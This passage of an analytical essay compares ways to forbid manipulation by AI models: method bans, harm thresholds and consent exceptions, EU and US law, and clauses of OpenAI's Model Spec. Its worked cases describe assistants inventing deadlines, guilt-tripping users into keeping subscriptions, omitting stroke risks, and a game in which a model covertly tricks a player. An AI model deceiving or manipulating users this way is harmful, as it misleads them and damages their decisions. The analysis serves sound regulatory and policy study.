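The main practical reason to ban a method is that a technique is often visible in the text. A reviewer can find an invented deadline in a test conversation before the product has customers, whereas refunds and complaints come later. El-Sayed and colleagues add that outcomes are harder to control because they have many causes besides the conversation. They also think more people agree that manipulation is harmful than agree that a particular outcome is. That is probably true of gaslighting, but less true of guilt and charm, since many philosophers defend milder forms of manipulation.

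Even trained reviewers cannot always see a technique in the text. Akbulut and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's replies, to find the eight cues. Its accuracy was about 95% against experts' labels on clear examples, but only 57% against other people's labels on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Some of the relevant facts are also missing from the conversation, such as whether a deadline is real or what the assistant left out. A company would need to know these facts to comply with a method ban, even though it wouldn't have to predict a technique's effects.

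### Too much and too little

Banning a list of techniques can rule out things that users need. In the medicine case, the safe reply mentions strokes, and it may well frighten the user. If a company trains its model to avoid frightening people, the model might give the calm, one-sided answer instead, and the ban would have caused the harm. Akbulut and colleagues' definition allows a truthful warning, because such a warning neither exaggerates nor invents a danger. A hurried reviewer might flag it anyway, and people will disagree about when fear becomes "excessive".

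Real deadlines raise the same problem. If a user's tax return is due at midnight and they are asking for film recommendations, a good assistant should probably press them a little to file it. True statements about other people are harder to judge. Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, to encourage the other 10%. Susser and colleagues think this could be manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden. But an assistant should give the same figure to a user who asks whether most people pay their taxes.

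A list of banned techniques also leaves some out. The eight cues do not include cherry-picking, flattery or false claims of expertise, although all three are on the earlier map. An assistant could therefore talk the user out of taking their tablets with selected facts, without using any of the cues. Charm is also missing, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of Irving's tactics begins with charming Tonya until she wants to please him. DarkBench, a test for manipulative design in AI models, uses a different list, which includes excessive agreement and tactics for keeping users.

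New tricks are a bigger problem, because a company cannot list what it has not thought of. When Uber drivers tried to stop work, the app might tell them that they were "$10 away from making $330". The figure could be accurate, but the target was arbitrary, and the message took advantage of people's preoccupation with goals. The budgeting app could likewise tell a user who wants to cancel that they are one day short of logging in 30 days in a row. This involves no guilt, fear, promise or deadline. The company could add streaks to its list once it noticed them, but by then users would have been seeing the message for months.

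### Repairing the list

One repair is to ban techniques only when they involve something false. An assistant could then mention a real deadline or a real danger but not an invented one. Reviewers can check such claims against the operator's records or a medical reference, and both the stroke warning and the tax deadline would pass. But the message about the 29-day streak would also pass, and so would the guilt trip if the team really had worked hard on the feature. The rule would also be easy to get round. An operator could make the discount really expire in ten minutes just to hurry people, and they would be as rushed as if the deadline were false.

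A company could instead define the techniques by what they do to reasoning, as El-Sayed and colleagues do. They borrow the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness and influence that counters reason by triggering emotions or desires that the person notices but that go against their own judgement. Under such a rule, a real ten-minute deadline could break the ban because it leaves the user little time to think, and so could an appeal to guilt that was entirely true.

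Banning techniques whatever their effect is difficult because a lot of good influence does not involve much reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage" a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that somebody then has to make a value judgment about how much is sufficient. Klenk objects that people often have good reasons to feel or do things without reflecting. An assistant that uses short, soothing sentences to calm a user having a panic attack is right not to invite them to deliberate.

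Reviewers would therefore need a more practical test, such as asking whether the message would still work if the assistant explained what it was doing. An invented deadline would fail if the assistant admitted making it up. A guilt trip would have less effect on most people if the assistant said it had mentioned the team to make them feel guilty. A warning about strokes would lose nothing if the assistant said it had mentioned them because the risk is real and it wanted the user to take it seriously. This test works well for hidden influence but less well for open influence. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising with no plans for children, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision.

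The most complete fix is to keep the list and add a general clause forbidding any other method that works by bypassing or impairing reasoning, including misleading omissions. Some consumer laws combine a blacklist with a general clause. Reviewers could apply the list to invented deadlines and fake credentials, and the clause to the 29-day streak and the medicine conversation. The clause brings back some of the uncertainty the list was meant to remove, since reviewers will disagree about what impairs reasoning.

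A company could reduce the disagreement by requiring any reviewer who relies on the clause to name the mistake that the message encourages. In the medicine case, the mistake is thinking that stopping the tablets carries little risk, and in the streak case, it is treating a 30-day streak as a reason to pay for another month. If the reviewer cannot name a mistake, the company allows the message. When the same mistake keeps coming up, the company can add the technique behind it to the list.

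### Asking to be persuaded

Users sometimes ask for the techniques that a method ban forbids. Tegan Cohen discusses an app that helps people quit smoking by using peer pressure and emotional appeals. Cohen classes this as persuasion, because users know the app is trying to influence them and it serves their own goal. On the hidden-influence view, the app is unobjectionable. Under Klenk's definition, the app might still be manipulative if its designers cared only about what worked, but that would not settle whether it was wrong. An exception for people who ask for such techniques is therefore easy to defend.

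The exception should apply only when the user requests the technique for a goal they have chosen. A customer who accepts an operator's terms, including a line about "persuasive messages", has not asked anyone to stop them from leaving. The request should also limit what the assistant may do. If a user asks the budgeting app to make them feel guilty about overspending, the assistant may do that, but it may not make them feel guilty about cancelling the subscription.

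It is harder to consent to deception than to pressure. A smoker who asks an assistant to make them feel guilty still has accurate facts and can decide that the guilt is not helping. A student can reasonably ask for fake essay deadlines, because they know which claims will be false. But a smoker who asks the assistant to lie about the dangers of smoking would no longer know which of its health claims to believe, even when deciding whether to see a doctor about a cough. Gaslighting is worse, since it damages the judgement the user would need to withdraw their consent. A company could reasonably let users ask for pressure, allow deception only where users know which claims will be false, and refuse gaslighting altogether.

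People also change their minds. A user might write in the morning, "Don't let me give up, whatever I say," and in the evening, "Stop this, I've had enough." Holding them to the first message could help if their willpower has failed, but they may equally have learned something during the day. The assistant usually can't distinguish the two cases. Because the ban is meant to protect the user's own decisions, the assistant should normally remind them once of the morning's message and then stop.

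Games need a slightly different exception, because hidden influence may be the point of the game. In *Make Me Say*, a text game that OpenAI has used as a test, an AI model has to get the other player to say a secret codeword without making that player suspicious. The other player is normally an AI too, but El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that a person could take its place. Someone who agrees to play has accepted that the model will try to trick them into saying the codeword, but not that it may trick them into buying something or revealing a password.

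The exception is riskier when the game is about a real belief. Suppose a user challenges an assistant to convince them, by any means, that a vaccine is dangerous. If the assistant invents a study and wins, the user may still believe in the study the next day. Researchers face a similar problem when they mislead people in experiments. Akbulut and colleagues told participants about invented investment funds and charities, then debriefed them with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. An assistant could likewise end the game by listing everything it made up. A more cautious company would let the assistant use any rhetoric but no invented facts.

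Users can also consent to techniques that harm them. An underweight user might ask an assistant to shame them whenever they eat more than 1,000 calories in a day. They know what the assistant would be doing and chose the goal themselves, so the consent exception would lift the ban on guilt. The shaming could still make them seriously ill, and the company would also need a harm threshold to forbid it.

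## How laws combine the two tests

A company that uses both a harm threshold and a method ban must choose between forbidding only messages that fail both tests and forbidding any message that fails either one. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have tried both approaches. Many of their laws also use a test between technique and harm, which is whether the influence distorted the person's decision. A user who keeps a subscription because of an invented deadline has made a distorted decision, even if the $12 doesn't matter to them.

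### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act deals with manipulation, and a regulator has to establish four things to show that a company has broken it:

1. The company put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
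3. The techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That behaviour caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

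The Commission reads the condition about techniques broadly. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people rating its answers rewarded them. A system that learned to send guilt-inducing messages because they held people's attention could meet this condition. But incidental manipulation does not meet it if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

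The harm condition narrows the ban much more. The Act does not define "significant harm", so the Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it builds up over time. A bruise would not normally be enough. The Commission also expects the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". So in the subscription case, an operator that takes an unwanted $12 from each of 50,000 users has probably not broken Article 5(1)(a), even though the users lose $600,000 in total.

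The Commission accepts that some manipulation will remain legal under the Act. One of its examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. Users may feel discomfort and stress, but the benefits to their health outweigh this, so the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm. The example is surprising because protecting individual autonomy is one of the Commission's reasons for the ban. In practice, damage to autonomy does not breach Article 5(1)(a) unless some further harm is likely.

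The medicine case is closer to the legal boundary. A stroke is clearly significant harm, and the Commission notes that accurate information can mislead when presented in a distorting way. The provider might reply that the one-sided answer was an accident. The Commission is willing to excuse some accidental falsehoods by chatbots, but less so in sensitive areas such as health. A regulator would probably want to know whether the provider had tested for one-sided medical answers and what it did about any it found.

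Breaching the bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission gives the example of an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits it would therefore have to fall under Article 5(1)(a).

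### Criticism of the draft

The Commission's first draft of the Act, published in 2021, was narrower. It covered subliminal techniques but not manipulative or deceptive ones in general, and counted only physical and psychological harm. Cohen argued that the harm condition would make the ban hard to use. A regulator would have to trace a person's injury back to a system that even experts struggle to explain, and would lose the case if the harm came from outside factors. The condition also missed collective harm. An AI system that manipulated thousands of voters might damage an election without injuring any of them.

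Cohen also doubted that regulators could identify subliminal techniques reliably. A hidden image is arguably no longer subliminal once a viewer notices it. Other material is visible but easy to overlook, such as the small print on a budget airline's website that offers a free alternative to the paid seat the site has preselected.

Lawmakers fixed part of this in the final text, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy law think tank. They added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm and harm to groups, and they covered systems that distort behaviour even if no one intended it. But regulators still have to show a causal link, and the law still excludes harm from outside factors that the company could not foresee. The Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

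Unlike the AI Act, the EU's older Audiovisual Media Services Directive doesn't require proof of any effect on the audience. It requires member states to ban subliminal techniques in commercial communications such as television advertisements. Cohen points out that the evidence on whether subliminal persuasion works is mixed. That would make it hard to win a case about subliminal messages under the AI Act, but it makes no difference under the directive.

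### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

EU consumer law has no significant-harm condition. Its main instrument is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Directive 2005/29/EC), which a court can apply in three stages, starting with the most specific.

An annex to the Directive contains a blacklist of practices that are unfair "in all circumstances". The original list had 31, and the EU has since added more. One listed practice is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time, to get an immediate decision and leave the consumer too little time to make an informed choice. The invented deadline in the subscription case fits this almost exactly, and the court does not have to ask whether anyone believed it or lost money.

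The European Parliament and Council also blacklisted one kind of guilt trip, in which a trader explicitly tells consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. The ban applies even if the claim is true, so it is a purer method ban than the ones on false claims. But it is so specific that an assistant could tell a departing user how hard the small team has worked, without mentioning anyone's job, and not clearly break it.

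If a practice is not on the blacklist, the court asks whether it is misleading or aggressive. A practice can mislead by giving false information, presenting true information deceptively, or leaving out something important. It is aggressive if it significantly impairs people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. In either case, it must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include keeping a product or using a contractual right, so deciding whether to cancel a subscription counts.

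A single appeal to guilt would probably pass this test. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits a person's ability to make an informed decision, and most people can ignore one such appeal. If the assistant repeated the appeal every time the user asked to cancel, the case against it would be stronger, because courts consider persistence and any disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract. The operator's hidden instruction could also be a problem, because a trader must make its commercial intent clear unless it is already clear from the context.

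Under the general clause, a practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive is still unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (roughly, the care and honesty expected of a decent business) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. This clause could cover tricks that nobody has listed yet, such as the message about the 30-day streak.

Courts use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and careful, would react, and they don't need a survey to do so. If a practice foreseeably distorts the choices of only a particularly vulnerable group, such as children, they consider the average member of that group instead. They can order a trader to stop without proof of loss or intent. They can also require the trader to produce evidence for its factual claims and treat a claim as false if the evidence is inadequate,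 which makes an invented deadline easier to challenge.

The Directive applies only to commercial practices. If the assistant in the medicine case is not promoting or selling anything, the Directive may well not cover its answer, however dangerous that answer is. The same answer could be a misleading omission if the operator sells a diet programme as an alternative to tablets.

### The Digital Services Act

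The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services, including social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its main targets are *dark patterns*, design choices that steer users into decisions they would not otherwise make. The article has no serious-harm test and no blacklist, so whether a design is legal depends on how it affects people's choices.

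The European Commission also treats dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act, but only when they are likely to cause significant harm. An AI feature on a social network could therefore break Article 25 but comply with the AI Act if the harm was small.

Article 25 applies to less than its wording suggests. It excludes practices "covered" by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by EU data protection law, and lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. On one reading, the Directive covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, so Article 25 would mainly protect other users, such as businesses that sell through a marketplace. On another, the Directive covers only the practices it forbids, so Article 25 can still apply to the rest. On either reading, Article 25 does not apply to a budgeting app that sells only its own subscription, because the app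 is not a platform. It is also unclear whether a sentence in a chat is part of an interface's design.

In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the law. One involved the blue check mark, which had once shown that an account was verified. The Commission found the mark deceptive because anyone could now buy it without an identity check.

The Act also addresses harm, but in separate duties. The largest platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the design of their services. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) connects the Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok to this broader approach, in which a platform's design can create risk even if no single post is illegal.

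### The US FTC Act

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, tests for unfairness and deception separately, and either one is enough to make a practice illegal.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, which means it is likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to show substantial injury, because it assumes that consumers are likely to suffer some injury if a false claim changes their choice.

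Unfairness is a harm test. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Florida's complaint against OpenAI follows the same pattern. The unfairness test does not require any particular technique, so it can cover harmful practices that involve no deception.

The invented deadline is probably deceptive, and it does not matter that each user loses only $12. The guilt trip is harder to challenge if everything in it is true, because the FTC would have to show that it is unfair, and a user can fairly easily avoid the charge by asking to cancel again. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC also wrote that emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But it accepted in the same statement that a small harm to many people can be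 substantial, so it can count the users' $600,000 as one injury. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act seem to rule that out.

In the medicine case, the FTC could argue that the assistant told a half-truth. The agency normally treats omissions about health as material, and a user who has never heard of the risk of stroke cannot reasonably avoid it. The FTC would still have to show that the answer was a commercial practice that the company was responsible for.

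The FTC has used these powers against dark patterns for years. Competition Policy International's *Dark Patterns* (2023) mentions settlements worth $350 million in late 2022 alone, although many businesses were still unsure what counted as a dark pattern. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

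| Law | Technique | Effect on the decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Material distortion, as an aim or an effect | Significant, and at least reasonably likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, blacklist | Any listed practice | No test | No test |
| Same Directive, other stages | Misleading, aggressive or short of professional diligence | Likely to change the average consumer's decision | No test |
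| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive, manipulative or otherwise distorting design | Impairs free and informed decisions | No test |
| FTC Act, deception | Misleading statement, omission or practice | Likely to affect the consumer's choice | No separate test |
| FTC Act, unfairness | None needed | Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury | Substantial, and not outweighed by benefits |

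### The arithmetic of "both" and "either"

The AI Act requires both a technique and harm to forbid a practice, while the FTC Act forbids a practice that fails either of its tests. This choice greatly affects how many mistakes a rule makes. Suppose a company applies a method test and a harm test to its assistant's messages, and everyone agrees which messages it should forbid. The method test misses 20% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. The harm test misses 40% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently.

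If the company forbids a message only when both tests flag it, it catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the bad messages and misses 52%. It wrongly forbids 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the acceptable ones. If it forbids a message when either test flags it, it misses only the bad messages that both tests miss, which is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of them. Acceptable messages pass both tests 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, so the company wrongly forbids 14.5% of them.

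Bad messages are usually rare, so these percentages can be misleading. The table below shows what happens with 100,000 messages, of which 2,000 are bad.

| Rule | Bad messages missed | Acceptable messages forbidden | Share of forbidden messages that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method test alone | 400 (20%) | 9,800 (10%) | 14% |
| Harm test alone | 800 (40%) | 4,900 (5%) | 20% |
| Both tests must flag it | 1,040 (52%) | 490 (0.5%) | 66% |
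| Either test may flag it | 160 (8%) | 14,210 (14.5%) | 11% |

Moving from "both" to "either" catches another 880 bad messages and forbids another 13,720 acceptable ones, or about 16 for each extra bad message. The stricter rule is worth adopting only if missing a bad message does more than about 16 times as much harm as forbidding an acceptable one. That might be true of medical advice, where a missed message could lead to a stroke, but it is unlikely to be true of restaurant recommendations.

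Real tests do not make mistakes independently. A calm conversation that leaves out one crucial fact could get past both a reviewer looking for manipulative techniques and one looking for danger. If the harm test missed every bad message that the method test missed, the "either" rule would miss 20% instead of 8%, and the "both" rule would miss 40% instead of 52%. The more the mistakes overlap, the less it matters how the company combines the tests. To benefit from having two tests, a company should base them on different information, such as the text of the reply for one and refunds or medical research for the other.

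The AI Act is a "both" rule, but a business in the EU must obey every law that applies to it, so in effect it faces an "either" rule. The blacklist bans the invented deadline, although the AI Act does not. The medicine conversation may fall under the AI Act but not consumer law. The guilt trip could be legal under both.

### When to fix the content of a law in advance

The blacklist and the AI Act's harm condition also differ in when their meaning is settled. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow calls a law a *rule* if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a *standard* if a court or regulator settles it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The blacklist's ban on falsely claiming that an offer is about to end is close to a rule, and the AI Act's "significant harm" condition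 is a standard.

Kaplow's argument is mainly about cost. A rule costs more to write than a standard because lawmakers have to study the problem first, but a standard costs more to use because people have to guess what it requires and courts have to work it out in each case. So a rule is cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule against invented deadlines costs €500,000 to write and €200 to apply in each case, while a general ban on unfair pressure costs €50,000 to write and €5,000 to apply. The rule costs €450,000 more at the start but saves €4,800 per case, so it becomes cheaper overall from the 94th case onwards. Invented deadlines are common and similar to one another, so a rule makes sense. Few people had seen anything like Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, so anyone writing a precise rule about them in 2020 would have had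 to guess what it should cover.

People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A small operator can read the blacklist in a few minutes, but it would need a lawyer to estimate what a regulator might consider significant harm, and it might not bother to hire one.

Kaplow thinks rules need not be crude, because lawmakers can write exceptions into them in advance, just as a court can consider special circumstances afterwards. A standard can also become more like a rule as courts apply it, because people can use each decision to predict how similar cases will turn out. The EU's Court of Justice has given more than 70 judgments on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so even the directive's general clauses are now fairly predictable. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is much newer, and the courts have had little chance to clarify it.

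A rule can also go out of date. The EU can change the blacklist only by revising the Directive, which is slow. In 2017 the Commission responded to complaints that companies were selling different versions of a product in different countries as if they were identical. Member states had until the end of 2021 to adopt the resulting provision into national law, and it did not add the practice to the blacklist.

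The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, may speed this up. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the Act would ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) describes a draft that blacklisted ten designs. Benton's *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (2026) reports that a separate reform could bring fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover.

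The proposal is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It also provides for delegated acts, which the Commission can adopt without a new law. If these powers extend to the list of banned designs, the Commission could add a new trick much sooner than through a new law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes much of the proposal but questions its scope and coherence. It also leaves open how well the proposal would protect consumers who deal with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

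### Rules written for AI models and chatbots

The laws above apply to what a business does to people. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, applies earlier, when a company is developing a model and deciding whether to release it. It helps companies show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Companies with the most capable models commit to assessing four systemic risks, including *harmful manipulation*, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

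The code's list of methods is so broad that it includes ordinary persuasion, so what the code covers depends mostly on scale and stakes. That makes it closer to a limit on total harm than to a method ban. It covers the manipulated election that Cohen was worried about, even if no individual voter suffers. It does little for a single user who loses $12, because the company assesses what the model could do across society, not whether each reply is acceptable.

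US states have begun to write narrower rules for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are under 18. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Regulators can check whether a chatbot gives the reminders without deciding whether it has manipulated anyone, but a chatbot that gives every reminder on time could still make a user feel guilty for leaving.

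California adds a harm test at a later stage. An operator breaks the law by leaving out the reminder, even if no one is harmed, but a person must have suffered an injury because of the violation to sue. An AI company could likewise choose its test according to how severe its response would be. Rewriting a reply that contains an invented deadline takes little effort, so the company can do it whenever the message fails either test. Cutting off an operator could destroy a business, so the company might do that only when the operator's conduct fails both tests.

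## What AI companies' documents say, and how each rule could be written

AI companies face the same choice as lawmakers, but their rules have to guide a model during a conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) has no single clause on manipulation. Several clauses limit influence, some based on the method, some on the harm and some on whose goal the influence serves.

These clauses appear in the October 2025 edition, which OpenAI has revised at least twice since. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December. OpenAI kept the red line on manipulation and the levels of authority in the December edition. The August 2026 update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. OpenAI also mentions "a few other small changes" in its release notes but names none that concern manipulation.

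### The clauses on influence

OpenAI's Model Spec opens with a few red lines that apply wherever people use its models. One bars anyone from using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to undermine human autonomy. This is close to a method ban, because nobody has to show that the manipulation hurt anyone. But "targeted or scaled" seems to add a condition about reach. An operator's standing instruction to make departing customers feel guilty would meet that condition, since every departing customer gets the message, but a single guilt trip that the model produced by accident might not. OpenAI doesn't define manipulation here, so the rule is easier to apply to clear cases than to borderline ones.

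Under OpenAI's rule **"Don't have an agenda,"** the model must never steer a user in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI justifies the rule on the grounds that forming opinions is a core part of a person's autonomy, which is an argument from process harm. However, the rule covers only the model's own agenda, so it doesn't apply when an operator tells an assistant to keep people from cancelling.

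The **"no other objectives"** clause also depends on the goal. The model may pursue only the goals its instructions give it, and OpenAI specifically rules out seeking revenue for OpenAI or other companies that provide language models. In its example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money, and mostly wants help with emails and small coding questions. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may well be enough. Telling the user they should definitely upgrade would break the rule, even if the model said nothing false.

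By March 2026 the clause also covered attention. OpenAI describes it as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This addresses the system described earlier, which tries many messages and keeps whichever holds people longest, by limiting what the company may reward. The word "non-beneficial" is open to argument. An hour of language practice, which is probably good for the user, looks the same in a record of minutes spent as an hour of flattery, which probably isn't. The commitment also covers only what OpenAI optimises for, so a separate business could still choose its own messages by how many customers they retain.

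OpenAI's section "Respect real-world ties" combines a rule about outcomes with a rule about method. The outcome rule says the model may not engage a user in any relationship that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships. The method rule says it may not escalate emotional closeness by flirting or being unduly familiar unprompted. If a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight, the model can offer to talk, but it should not reply that it wishes it could hold them and that they are special to it. A reviewer can apply the method rule to that one reply, but would need to know much more about the user's life to apply the outcome rule.

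A related OpenAI clause on delusions says the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without affirming or escalating groundless beliefs that might lead to distress. In one example, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, and the model should ask whether there were times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. The clause restricts a method, agreement, but only when the belief is groundless and might lead to distress, so it would apply to conversations like Allan Brooks's.

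**Political manipulation.** OpenAI's rule is that the model must not produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The model may write a candidate's speech for a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Most of the rule concerns text for other people, but one example concerns the model's own user. A 41-year-old father of two daughters, interested in AI policy, is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get round the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

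### Persuasion by request

OpenAI lets users ask its models for persuasion, except targeted political persuasion. If a user writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind", the model should argue for taxes. Replying that the user is entitled to their opinion would break the rules. OpenAI notes beside the example that "most persuasion is permitted by request".

OpenAI treats uninvited persuasion differently. If a user insists that the Earth is flat and shows no interest in the evidence, the model should say that scientists disagree and that it isn't there to persuade anyone. It may point out that a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, but OpenAI says the intention is "never to persuade the user".

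That distinction is less clear than it sounds. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter. The model should pause before writing it and remind them that they were saving for a house. This is persuasion in the broad sense, since the reminder may well change what the user does. It is acceptable because the model uses a true and relevant fact, serves a goal the user chose and leaves the decision to them. OpenAI would describe this example more accurately if it said that the model may persuade without being asked, but only briefly and with honest reasons.

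### Who can override each clause

OpenAI assigns most clauses a level of authority. There are five levels:

1. **Root.** Nobody can override the clause in a conversation, including OpenAI.
2. **System.** Only OpenAI can override it.
3. **Developer.** Operators can override it.
4. **User.** Operators and users can override it, but only with an explicit instruction.
5. **Guideline.** Operators and users can override it, and the context is enough. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

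OpenAI prefers to put each clause as low on this list as it can, to avoid being paternalistic. A clause's level affects users at least as much as its wording does.

| Clause | What the test depends on | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Red line on manipulation | Method and reach | A company commitment, outside the five levels |
| Don't have an agenda | Whose goal it serves | None shown |
| No other objectives | Whose goal it serves | Root |
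| Targeted political manipulation | Method and target | Root |
| Respect real-world ties | Outcome and method | Root |
| Delusions | Method and likely distress | Root |
| Do not lie | Method | User |
| Don't be sycophantic (flattering or agreeing to please) | Method | User |

OpenAI's general rules against lying and flattery are only defaults. In one example, an operator tells its assistant, Fred, to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI wants the model to comply. OpenAI adds that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies, which it can enforce against the operator's account. So in some cases users have to rely on the operator's contract, rather than the model, for protection.

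OpenAI's own products have stronger protection. In ChatGPT, customisation should never override any rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law, and OpenAI promises never to use its own instructions to compromise the model's objectivity. It encourages other businesses to follow the same principles but does not require it.

It defends this latitude partly on the grounds that operators who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose business to competitors. That is plausible when users can see the restriction, such as a recipe app that won't discuss sport, but less convincing for retention messages. A user who doesn't know that the assistant has instructions to keep them from leaving has no particular reason to switch, and someone who can't manage to cancel is not in a good position to do so.

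### How the Model Spec applies to the two cases

In the subscription case, the operator has told the assistant to keep users from cancelling but hasn't said how. The assistant may give users true reasons to stay. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a shop tells its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products.

The invented deadline breaks "Do not lie", because a general instruction to retain customers is not an explicit instruction to lie to them. An explicit order to lie would override that default, but the red line may still apply, and so may a system-level clause requiring the model to operate within applicable law. In the EU, the blacklist bans this practice, so the model should not follow the order there. Elsewhere, the answer could depend on whether the model recognises the order as part of a manipulative or unlawful scheme.

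The guilt trip is the hardest reply to classify. If the team really did work hard, the message isn't a lie. It serves the operator's agenda rather than the model's, and it doesn't involve politics, delusions or a close relationship. The only remaining rule that might apply is the red line, which depends on the undefined word "manipulation", so reasonable readers could disagree about whether the Model Spec forbids the message.

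Under another clause, operators' instructions are private by default, but the model must not quietly apply them in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has marked them as confidential. For example, an assistant told to use only metric units should mention that it can't answer in miles. By the same reasoning, an assistant that keeps changing the subject when someone asks to cancel should probably say it has been asked to discuss other options first.

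In the medicine case, the one-sided answer falls under "Do not lie", which covers deliberately withholding facts that would materially change the user's understanding. The rule may not apply if the model left out the risk of a stroke by accident. Other defaults help, such as suggesting a qualified professional for medical questions. But suppose the operator sells a diet programme and orders the assistant not to mention strokes. Explicit instructions can override the honesty default, and the root clause on preventing physical harm is about *imminent* harm, whereas the stroke may be years away. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm among its general goals, which the model can use to interpret unclear rules, but these goals are not direct instructions. The root clauses therefore give rather little explicit protection in the most dangerous conversation in either case.

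### Explicit rules or judgement

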